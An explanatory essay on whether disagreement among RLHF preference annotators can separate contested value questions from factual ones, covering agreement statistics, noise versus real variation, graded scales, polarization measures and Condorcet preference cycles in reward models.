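# Can annotator disagreement separate contested questions from factual ones?

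## What annotator disagreement is and what it might reveal

Annotator disagreement occurs when people judge the same item differently. Annotators are people whom a company or research group pays or recruits to label text or judge a language model's writing. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments and train models on them, because many qualities of a good answer, such as tact or clarity, have no automatic test. Annotators often disagree. One of them may have misread the prompt, or the prompt may concern a topic like the death penalty, where two people can read the prompt correctly, know the same facts and still want different answers.

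Developers have reason to treat these cases differently. A factual question is one that evidence or calculation can in principle settle, whether or not people agree on the answer, and a model should get it right. The answer to a value-laden question depends on what someone holds to be good, right or important. Some value-laden questions are also contested, meaning that informed people answer them differently for reasons that evidence alone does not settle. A model that always answers contested questions one way takes a side on behalf of all its users. Sorting prompts by hand is slow, and annotators' votes already exist, so an obvious shortcut is to mark a prompt as contested whenever annotators split over it.

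### How votes become a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it in four steps. Annotators rank a model's possible outputs. If several people judged the same output, the developer merges their rankings. The developer then trains a reward model on the rankings to score any response, and finally trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The most common item is a preference pair, in which annotators see one prompt with two responses and choose the better one.

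RLHF is now only part of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Human votes matter most on tasks without such a check, which are also the tasks that involve values and tastes.

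Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* how they built a dataset of more than 40,000 preference pairs at the chip company NVIDIA, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators picked one of six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and explained the choice in a sentence or two. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The team removed every pair that drew such a rejection. For each remaining pair, it kept the three votes closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those votes were more than two points apart. The team reasoned that a gap that wide meant the task was "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something. The rule therefore removes pairs on which annotators' values clash as well as pairs they read carelessly.

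Merging votes into a majority label loses information even on the pairs that are kept. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose three of four annotators prefer A. A model that fits all four votes should settle on a gap of about 1.1 between the scores, which corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. Training on only the majority label instead pushes the gap as wide as it will go, just as it would for a 4–0 vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes majority vote as the standard way to merge. It reports that reward models favoured one response on divided pairs about as firmly as on agreed ones, even after training on every individual vote.

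Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how much is lost by keeping only one winning response. They recruited 20 Malaysian participants to judge model responses to 107 prompts about Malaysian life. Three people judged three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses won a majority, so keeping a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted. Chance could produce a similar figure, since participants accepted 65 percent of everything they rated, and independent coin tosses with that bias would give two or more majority-backed responses on about 80 percent of prompts. The count shows how much is discarded by keeping a single winner, but not whether the discarded answers had good reasons behind them. To examine those reasons, Chua and colleagues turn to the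 participants' written justifications.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) spells out the assumptions under which merging annotators' labels makes sense: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and merging recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. For Coyne, whether the last assumption holds depends on the annotators' role. If they supply evidence about a fact, a single label is defensible, because a majority of reasonably reliable judges tends to be right. If they represent a population, the share of votes on each side is itself the finding, and there is no reason to expect high agreement.

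Developers have differed on whether to select annotators for agreement. Coyne recounts that when OpenAI's researchers hired annotators for the InstructGPT model in 2022, they screened applicants partly on whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them on agreement. Annotators who passed an agreement test will presumably disagree with each other less often, whatever the questions, so the amount of disagreement in a dataset partly reflects how its annotators were selected.

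### Measuring disagreement

The table below shows invented votes by four annotators on six preference pairs. The last column gives the entropy of each vote, which is zero when all four agree and one when they split evenly between two options.

| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Votes for A and B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 4–0 | 0 |
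| 2 | A | A | A | B | 3–1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | A | B | A | B | 2–2 | 1 |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | 0–4 | 0 |
| 5 | B | B | A | B | 1–3 | 0.81 |
| 6 | A | B | B | A | 2–2 | 1 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Annotators 1 and 2 match on four of the six pairs, or 67 percent. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates p_e by multiplying the two annotators' rates of choosing each label and adding the products. Annotator 1 chose A for four of the six pairs and annotator 2 chose it for two, so p_e is (4/6 × 2/6) + (2/6 × 4/6), or 0.44, and kappa is 0.40.

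Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators and tolerates missing votes. Its formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e. For simple labels like these, D_o is how often two votes on the same item differ, and D_e is how often they would differ by chance. Four annotators allow six comparisons on each pair, or 36 in all, and the votes differ in 14 of them, so D_o is 0.39. Two votes drawn at random from the 24 in the table would differ with probability 12/23, or 0.52, which makes alpha 0.25. For two annotators with complete data, alpha and kappa are close but not equivalent, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) treats them as equivalent. Alpha for annotators 1 and 2 alone is 0.39, which differs from their kappa because alpha calculates chance disagreement from the pooled votes rather than from each annotator's own votes.

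Kappa and alpha describe a whole set of items, but a developer deciding about a single prompt needs a measure for one item, such as entropy. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of votes for each option. With four annotators choosing between two responses, the measure is coarse because it can take only the three values in the table.

Agreement scores are also easy to misread. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable, though James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. Suppose two annotators each approve 95 of 100 answers and reject five, with no answer rejected by both. They agree on 90 percent of the answers, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so kappa falls just below zero. Kappa is low here because the annotators approved most of the answers, not because the answers are controversial.

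Filtering also affects measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and attribute it partly to removing outlying votes and pairs on which annotators were divided. Zhang and colleagues kept the divided pairs in two other preference datasets and got 0.27 and 0.39 on the same measure. The datasets also differ in prompts, annotators and rating scales, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone.

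### Three patterns a flag could use

A flag is a rule that marks a prompt as contested based on the disagreement it produces. Three patterns of disagreement could trigger a flag. Low agreement means that annotators match one another little more often than chance, so kappa or alpha is near zero across a set of prompts, such as all those on one topic. A split majority is a nearly even vote on one pair, as on pairs 3 and 6 in the table.

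A cycle is a set of preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It takes at least three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with two responses per prompt cannot contain one. A cycle can arise even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. If one annotator ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce a cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself.

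### Six kinds of question

The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, reported that they repeatedly found preference pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context, and hard even for trained annotators to decide. The table below sorts prompts into six kinds to make the differences between these conditions clearer. The capital of Italy example comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), the Malaysian question from survey results cited by Chua and colleagues, and the database and recipe prompts from the preference data of Zhang and colleagues.

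| Kind of question | Example | Disagreement expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | What is the capital of Italy? | No |
| Fact that the public disputes | Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | Yes |
| Value question with near-universal agreement | Is it wrong to torture an animal for fun? | No |
| Contested value question | Should Malaysia keep its privileges for Bumiputera citizens? | Yes |
| Ambiguous request | Pretend you are a PostgreSQL server. | Yes |
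| Matter of taste | Write a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". | Yes |

Research has answered the vaccine question with a no, but annotators from a divided public will still disagree about it. The Malaysian question has no such answer. Bumiputera is the official category for Malays and indigenous peoples, and in a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49 percent favoured keeping Bumiputera privileges while 48 percent favoured equal treatment. The two responses to the database prompt followed different but sensible readings of the request. One described itself as a robust server, and the other displayed a command line and waited. Both bean recipes were in nonsense verse, and people chose between them by which verse they liked.

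So annotators normally disagree on four kinds of question, and only one of the four is a contested question of value. A flag that only detects disagreement would mark the questions about vaccines, Bumiputera privileges, the database and refried beans in the same way, although a good assistant would state the fact about vaccines, ask the database user what they wanted and pick a style for the recipe. The flag would also miss the question about animal cruelty, which depends on values but produces a unanimous vote.

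The "no" entries in the table assume careful, competent annotators. People can disagree about a settled fact when the question is hard enough, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that its annotators were not experts in every type of math and coding problem.

These kinds also have no sharp boundaries. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia itself formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The question looks factual but is ambiguous, and someone from Sabah may well feel that choosing a date means choosing whose history counts. If two annotators chose 1957 and two chose 1963, the votes wouldn't show whether they disagreed about a fact, the meaning of the question, or whose history counts.

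### From error to information

Researchers long took a split vote as a sign that somebody was wrong. The classic model comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer made mistakes in a patient's record when the true answer was unknown. Their model assumes that every item has one hidden correct label and that every observer has their own error rates. The algorithm estimates the labels from the votes, uses those labels to estimate each observer's error rates, then re-estimates the labels with more weight on the reliable observers, and repeats until the estimates settle. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, observes that a model of this sort attributes disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to ambiguity in the item. That is a fair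 assumption about a patient's symptoms, but the same algorithm run on votes about the death penalty would still return a "true" label and score the dissenters as error-prone.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged the assumption that each example has one correct label. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that described the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were in short supply, because it only implies that antibiotics treat the disease. The spread of votes measured how clear the sentence was. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement "is not noise but signal", and their method, CrowdTruth, keeps the full count of votes for each sentence.

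They also showed how annotation rules can create artificial agreement. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from" Washington counted as placing her in Washington.

Aroyo and Welty treated only some disagreement as signal. Their method first sets aside unclear sentences, so that workers aren't penalised for them, and then marks a worker as low quality if that worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and seldom agrees with anyone else. The method also needs many votes. In a task with more than a dozen possible labels, the spread of answers stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence. A choice between two responses may need fewer, but the preference datasets described above have only three to five workers per comparison. A later CrowdTruth paper, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing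 Ground Truth* (2018), argues that datasets rarely record disagreement because they have too few annotators to show the range of opinion or because a majority vote erases it.

Plank distinguishes human label variation from annotation error, terms that many researchers now use. Human label variation means differences between labels that have valid reasons, such as an ambiguous text or several correct answers. Annotation error means a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" for the valid kind because it suggests that two views cannot both hold. The definitions are clear, but Plank calls separating errors from valid variation in real data an important challenge that researchers have largely overlooked.

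Perspectivism, the view that language researchers should keep and model differing labels instead of merging them into one, grew out of this work. But Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the field still mostly treats disagreement as noise to remove. They want researchers to treat it as a "high-fidelity signal" instead. That goes further than Plank's distinction allows, because slips and misreadings also cause disagreement.

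### Two ways for a flag to fail

Using disagreement as a flag is a more specific idea than perspectivism. A developer would collect several votes on each prompt and flag those with low agreement, a split majority or a cycle. The flagged prompts would be handled separately, and the developer would train on the rest as usual. This works only if these patterns distinguish contested questions from everything else that divides annotators.

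One possible error is to discard a real difference in values as noise. A filter may remove a response pair that annotators disagree on before anyone examines it, or the annotators may not include the people who would have dissented. In the Malaysian survey, 73 percent of young Malay respondents favoured Bumiputera privileges. Three annotators drawn at random from that group would all favour the privileges about 39 percent of the time, and a reward model would then learn their answer as if it were a fact.

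The opposite error is to treat noise as legitimate difference. When a misreading or a hard calculation splits the vote, the system flags the question as contested and gives users a survey of viewpoints, even though the question has a correct answer. Public doubt about vaccines can also split the vote without anyone misreading anything. A stricter threshold reduces this error but misses more contested questions. With four votes on a preference pair, the developer can only choose between flagging any dissent and flagging only even splits.

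## What a split vote can and cannot show

A 2–2 vote can come from a divided population or from annotators who agree but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose half the population favours response A and half favours response B, and a developer picks four annotators at random. Six of the 16 possible vote sequences contain two of each, so the chance of a 2–2 vote is 0.375. Now suppose everyone favours A, but each annotator independently gives the wrong label 20 percent of the time through haste or misreading. The chance of a 2–2 vote is then 6 × 0.2² × 0.8², or about 0.154.

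An even split is therefore about 2.4 times as likely when the population is divided as when it agrees, so it is weak evidence of division if divided prompts are rare. The table below shows the results of applying three possible flags to 1,000 prompts, assuming the population is evenly divided on 100 and agrees on the other 900.

| Flag | Divided prompts flagged (of 100) | Other prompts flagged (of 900) | Share of flagged prompts that are divided |
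|---|---|---|---|
| 4 annotators, any dissent | 88 | 530 | 14% |
| 4 annotators, 2–2 vote | 38 | 138 | 21% |
| 20 annotators, vote between 8–12 and 12–8 | 74 | 29 | 72% |

Twenty annotators distinguish a divided population from one that agrees much better, because errors rarely produce a near-even vote. A vote between 8–12 and 12–8 has a probability of 0.737 in the divided population and 0.032 in the population that agrees. Three annotators, a common number in preference datasets, can't split evenly. If the developer flags every 2–1 vote, the population is divided on about 15 percent of the flagged prompts.

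These figures depend heavily on the assumed error rate. The 21 percent in the table becomes 46 percent if the error rate is 10 percent, and 14 percent if it is 30 percent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. On a choice between two options, a random error rate of 15 percent would produce about that much inconsistency, so the table's assumed rate of 20 percent is a little pessimistic but plausible. The figures depend just as much on the share of divided prompts. On a topic where half the prompts divide the population, 71 percent of 2–2 votes would come from divided prompts. Knowing the topic could then help about as much as adding 16 annotators.

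### Hard questions and small minorities

Annotators also make more mistakes on harder questions. If 40 percent of them get a factual question wrong, a group of 20 has a 56 percent chance of splitting between 8–12 and 12–8. If 100 of the 900 other prompts are this hard, the share of flagged prompts that are divided falls from 72 to 47 percent, even with 20 annotators. A much larger sample could distinguish a 60–40 population from a 50–50 one, but it wouldn't help with a factual question so hard that everybody guesses, because guesses would also split about evenly.

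Some questions are that hard. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment in which untrained people tried to tell whether a person or the language model GPT-3 had written a text, and did no better than chance. Each text had a definite author, yet independent guesses would divide the votes about evenly. (Chance-level accuracy could also mean that the same texts fooled everyone, in which case the votes would be lopsided and often wrong.)

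Conversely, a real difference in values can look like error when the split is uneven. Suppose 80 percent of people favour A, 20 percent favour B, and nobody makes mistakes. Every possible vote then has exactly the same probability as in the population where everyone favours A and errs 20 percent of the time, so nobody could tell the two populations apart from vote counts alone. The 20-annotator flag would miss this disagreement 97 percent of the time. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which machine learning practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise.

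### Two camps or many coin tosses

Collecting more votes can't show whether an even split comes from firm disagreement or from guessing. If one population has two equal camps, each certain of its answer, and everyone in another decides by tossing a coin, a randomly chosen annotator from either population picks A with probability one half. If the populations are large and the annotators vote independently, any particular sequence of n votes also has the same probability in both, (1/2)ⁿ. A million votes would give a precise estimate of the 50 percent, but no evidence about which population produced it.

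A split vote can come from annotators with firm but opposing preferences, or from annotators with no real preference. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of one annotator who loves iced coffee and another who prefers it hot. Their combined choices are split nearly 50-50, although neither annotator is in doubt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people sometimes answer without an underlying preference.

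Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous votes leave open. They describe the population's response to one preference pair with three numbers:

- μ is the average leaning, from −1 if everyone always chooses B to +1 if everyone always chooses A.
- τ is the variance of that leaning between people, so it measures stable disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that favour neither side, such as ties and refusals. When the interface forces a choice, a coin toss replaces these responses.

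The probability of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α, so the same votes fit any α up to 1 − |μ| and any τ up to 1 − α − μ². An 80–20 vote gives μ = 0.6, so τ could be anywhere from 0 (everyone leans the same way and sometimes errs) to 0.64 (there are two firm camps). Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous votes to tell apart two populations with the same μ will be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

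An even vote (μ = 0) has three extreme explanations. The population may consist of two firm camps, of people whose preference changes from moment to moment, or of people who see no difference but have to choose anyway. The table shows how other data could distinguish these explanations.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers on two occasions | People choose "no preference" if allowed |
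|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm, equal camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference fluctuates | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### Extra labels that break the tie

Asking annotators the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement is stable. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, is exactly τ/2. In the 80–20 vote, two random people disagree 32 percent of the time. If nobody changes their answer, the difference is 0.32 and τ is 0.64. If people disagree with their own earlier answers as often as they disagree with each other, τ is zero and there are no camps.

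The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their stable view. Someone who answered at random the first time and repeated that answer from memory would wrongly appear to hold a stable view. The method also needs a lot of data on each pair. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 anonymous votes per pair, plus up to 64 pairs of repeat labels and 64 votes with a "no preference" option. A real dataset with three to five votes per pair would have to pool data across many prompts.

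Pooling can work without asking anyone the same question twice if the developer knows which labels came from the same person. Suppose the same four annotators split 2–2 on ten prompts about immigration. If they belong to two camps, the same pairs will agree every time. If they answer at random, annotator 1 is equally likely to agree with annotator 2, 3 or 4 on each prompt, so the chance of the same pairing on all ten is (1/3)⁹, or about one in 20,000. Statistical models of annotator groups are designed to detect this kind of pattern.

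Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into an estimator in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that no standard estimator can use anonymous comparisons to reliably recover how much preferences vary between people, but that labels from each person on two different prompts are enough. A model trained on these labels predicts how likely one person is to make any given pair of choices. The developer then gives the model the same comparison twice, and subtracts the square of the probability of choosing B once from the probability that one person would choose B both times. The result is 0.25 if people form two equal camps that always choose differently, and zero if everyone chooses by coin toss. The estimate is reliable only if the model generalises well from pairs of different prompts to pairs of identical ones.

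*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies datasets with one choice per annotator. If half the annotators have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, they split evenly on every pair of responses, whatever those tastes are. Even an unlimited number of annotators couldn't reveal what they disagree about. To address this, a developer who never learns who gave which label could offer three responses instead of two.

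Offering annotators three options can distinguish a group that is divided about length from one that doesn't care about it. Suppose half the annotators score long, medium and short summaries at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. Both halves choose between pairs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and among three options according to its extension. Votes on every pair split 50–50, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when annotators choose among all three, about 44 percent pick the long summary, 12 percent the medium and 44 percent the short. If nobody cared about length, each summary would get a third of the votes.

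Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that single choices among three options can reveal the whole mix of preferences. The theorem requires, among other things, that the responses vary enough and that people's preferences don't affect which responses they see. It also assumes a particular form of random error. Without that assumption, the 44–12–44 result could come from a population in which everyone chooses at random with those odds.

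Three-way choices gave a modest gain over pairs in the simulation, which included two personalities with exactly opposite tastes. The grouping method predicted these two personalities' choices with 58 percent accuracy from three-way choices, compared with 52 and 55 percent from pairs. Models that knew each simulated person's type reached 76 and 77 percent. The proof guarantees recovery from unlimited data, but results from a real dataset may fall well short of full recovery.

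None of these methods shows that stable disagreement between annotators comes from their values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that it may come from different readings of the task or different standards for judging answers. In the immigration example, two of the annotators may prefer longer responses. Stable disagreement can also come from factual mistakes, since people who wrongly believe that vaccines cause autism will give the same answer if asked again next month.

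### What graded scales add

A graded scale can show some of the differences that a forced choice hides. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), ratings of 1, 1, 5, 5 suggest two opposed camps, while ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 suggest shared indifference. Both sets have the same average, and a forced choice could turn both into a 2–2 vote. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* filter described above would discard a pair with two votes for "much better" on each side but keep one with two votes for "slightly better" on each side.

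Measures of spread, such as variance, can still fail to show that annotators are split into camps. For example, one set of ratings from 30 annotators might contain each score from 1 to 5 six times, while another contains five 1s, ten 2s, no 3s, ten 4s and five 5s. Both sets have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, but only the second is bimodal, meaning that its ratings form two peaks. Normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU) is designed to detect this difference. In a bar chart of ratings with a single peak, the bars never get taller as you move away from the tallest one. As Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) explain in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, nDFU is the largest rise from one bar to the next when moving away from the tallest bar, divided by the tallest bar's height. It is 0 for the evenly spread ratings and 1 for the two-peaked ones.

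With four annotators, nDFU is unreliable. Ratings of 1, 2, 4, 5 score 1, and so do 2, 2, 4, 4, because the measure ignores how far apart the peaks are. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos warn that estimates from so few ratings are extremely noisy, and find that about 20 annotators per comment are usually enough to link polarization to particular groups. In two datasets with five or six annotators per comment, they found comments where every possible group of three or more annotators was still polarized. They found none in two datasets with at least 70 annotators per comment. This difference is partly a result of the number of annotators, because among 70 ratings on a short scale at least three must be the same, and the three people who gave them count as an unpolarized group.

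Rating scales have drawbacks too. Xu and Jurgens report that finer ratings vary more than two-way labels, so some of the extra detail is noise. Two peaks in the ratings also don't prove that annotators hold two opposing views, because people who picked 1 or 5 at random would produce two peaks as well. Annotators may be unlikely to err that way, but an ambiguous prompt with two sensible readings could easily produce the same ratings.

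### The polarization index

If the developer can sort annotators into groups, a different measure becomes available. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, describe a polarization index for hate speech labels that is high when each group agrees internally but the groups disagree with each other. For k groups, the index of item i is

P(i) = (1/k) Σ a(Gᵢʷ) × (1 − a(Gᵢ)),

where Gᵢʷ is the set of labels from group w, the sum runs over the groups and Gᵢ is the set of all labels on the item. The function a measures agreement as χ²/n, where n is the number of labels and χ² is a statistic for how far the labels depart from an even spread. (The printed formula has 1 − χ²/n, but the paper's worked examples use χ²/n.) With two possible labels, a is simply the squared difference between their shares of the vote, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.

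If one group of three annotators votes 0, 0, 0 and the other votes 1, 1, 1, agreement is 1 within each group and 0 overall, so the index is 1. If the first group votes 1, 0, 0 instead, its internal agreement is (2/3 − 1/3)², or 0.11. Overall agreement, now on a 4–2 vote, also happens to be 0.11. The index is then ½ × (0.11 + 1) × (1 − 0.11), or 0.49.

The result means little if someone chooses the groups after seeing the vote, because any 2–2 vote can be divided into two unanimous pairs, which gives an index of 1. Even with two groups of two annotators fixed in advance, a third of 2–2 votes produced by coin tosses would have an index of 1. The index therefore needs groups based on the annotators' backgrounds or on how they voted across many items.

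In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Akhtar, Basile and Patti had no background information with which to group the annotators, so they tried every division into two groups and kept the one with the highest average index across the dataset. This method always produces two groups, even if the annotators label at random. As a rough check, two groups with firmly different views should agree far more among themselves than with each other, and these groups barely did. For racism, kappa was 0.23 among all annotators and 0.22 and 0.25 within the two groups. For homophobia it was 0.35 overall and 0.40 and 0.39 within the groups, and for sexism it was 0.58 overall and 0.53 and 0.64 within the groups.

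## Preference cycles in theory and in election data

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described a paradox in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose a prompt asks how a town should use a budget surplus, and the responses recommend a tax cut (A), a new school (B) and a new road (C). If three annotators rank them A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No annotator has made a mistake, but whichever response the developer picks, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

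Annotators who share one ranking can produce cycles only by making mistakes, but mistakes can produce cycles more often than some deep political divisions do. A cycle is therefore not necessarily a better sign of a contested question than a split vote.

### How often cycles appear by chance

Suppose annotators have no preference among A, B and C, and an odd number of them guess on each pair. Each of the three majorities is then an independent coin toss, which gives eight equally likely outcomes. Six match a ranking and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, so guessing produces a cycle 25 percent of the time.

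Annotators who hold rankings produce fewer cycles, even if the rankings are random. Anyone with a ranking who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, which makes the majority preferences more likely to form a ranking too. Three annotators produce a cycle only if they hold the three rankings in the town example, or the three that produce the reverse cycle. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 percent. In a very large electorate whose members each draw one of the six rankings at random, the probability of a cycle is about 8.8 percent.

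Annotators with the same preferences can produce cycles too. Suppose everyone prefers A to B to C, three annotators vote on each pair, and each vote has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The majority on a given pair is then wrong 10.4 percent of the time, and the three majorities form a cycle 9.3 percent of the time. The table compares this with other cases.

| Population | Annotators | Chance of a cycle |
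|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees but errs on 20% of votes | Three on each pair | 9% |
| Everyone guesses | Any odd number on each pair | 25% |
| Two camps with opposite rankings | The same three on every pair | 0% |
| Two equal camps with opposite rankings | Three new ones for each pair | 25% |
| All six rankings equally common | The same three on every pair | 5.6% |
| All six rankings equally common | A very large electorate | 8.8% |
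| Three equal camps with the rankings in the town example | The same three on every pair | 22% |
| Three equal camps with the rankings in the town example | A very large electorate | 100% |

Whether two opposed camps of annotators produce cycles depends on how the developer assigns the work. They never do when the same annotators judge every pair, because the larger camp wins all three votes. If the developer recruits new annotators for each pair, the winning camp may change from pair to pair, and two equal camps produce cycles exactly as often as guessing does.

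With only three annotators, Condorcet's three camps produce cycles slightly less often than guessing does, because at least two of the annotators usually come from the same camp and outvote the third. With 21 annotators on each pair, the cycle rate in the first row falls from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent. But when everyone guesses, cycles still appear a quarter of the time, however many people vote.

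### Opinions along one line

Many political disagreements have a structure that rules out cycles. Suppose three responses to a prompt about gun laws recommend loose, moderate and strict rules. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite position on the line from loose to strict and likes other positions less the further they are from it on either side. Nobody then ranks the moderate response last, because people who want loose rules prefer moderate ones to strict ones, and people who want strict rules prefer moderate ones to loose ones.

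In a cycle, every response loses to another, so the moderate response would have to lose to either the loose or the strict one. Suppose a majority prefers loose rules to moderate ones. The only single-peaked ranking that puts loose above moderate is loose, moderate, strict, so everyone in that majority must hold it. Their votes then decide all three comparisons in that order, which rules out a cycle. The same reasoning applies if strict beats moderate. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) trace the single-peaked condition to work that Duncan Black published in 1948.

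The proof does not depend on how sharply people disagree. Suppose 49 percent rank the responses loose, moderate, strict from best to worst, another 49 percent rank them in reverse, and the last 2 percent prefer moderate, then loose, then strict. All three pairwise votes come out 51–49, and there is no cycle. Flagging close votes would catch this question if enough people voted, but flagging cycles would miss it.

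Cycles become possible when the options can't be ordered along a single line. The town's three spending options have no natural order, so a resident might rank any of them last. A language model's responses to a prompt may also differ in length, tone and accuracy, which gives annotators more ways to disagree. Cycles are therefore more plausible in preference data than in a simple left–right contest, even on prompts where annotators' political values don't affect their rankings.

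### What a reward model can represent

Cycles also matter for training, because a reward model that gives each response one score cannot reproduce them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair of responses is tied, such a model can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if there are no cycles.

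A suitable model exists whenever there is no cycle, because some response must then beat all the others. If every response lost to another, you could keep moving from each response to one that beats it until you returned to one you had already visited, which would complete a cycle. The unbeaten response gets the highest score, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining responses, so the best of them gets the next highest score. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer only needs to check groups of three responses.

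This definition of success is weak because it covers only the order of the scores. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, a reward model captures the preference by scoring that response higher. The usual Bradley–Terry formula also constrains the size of each majority. If A beats B by 60–40 and B beats C by 60–40, the formula predicts that A will beat C by about 69–31. If A actually beat C by 55–45, there would be no cycle, but the model could not fit all three votes exactly.

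Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three annotators each independently draw a strict ranking of all n responses. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle is no less than 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance rises quickly because larger sets contain more separate groups of three responses, each of which may contain a cycle. With three annotators, the chance of a cycle is 5.6 percent for three responses and at most 22 percent for four. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one of those groups contains a cycle is 44 percent. With 300 responses it is 99.7 percent, even before counting groups that overlap.

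A similar bound holds for the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants in the bound now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

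These results are narrower than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random person prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. If the weights differ, a majority of the population always prefers the response with the higher weight, so the population has no cycles. The cycles come from asking only a few people. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, the population's majorities rank A above B above C, yet three annotators produce a cycle about 2.5 percent of the time. A reward model that learned the weights would represent the population's majorities correctly despite those cycles.

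Real populations may still contain cycles that no sample size would remove. As a rough check, Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six possible rankings at random and found that about 6 percent of these populations had a cycle. They acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses, far fewer than in the proofs that cycles are nearly certain.

### Models that allow cycles

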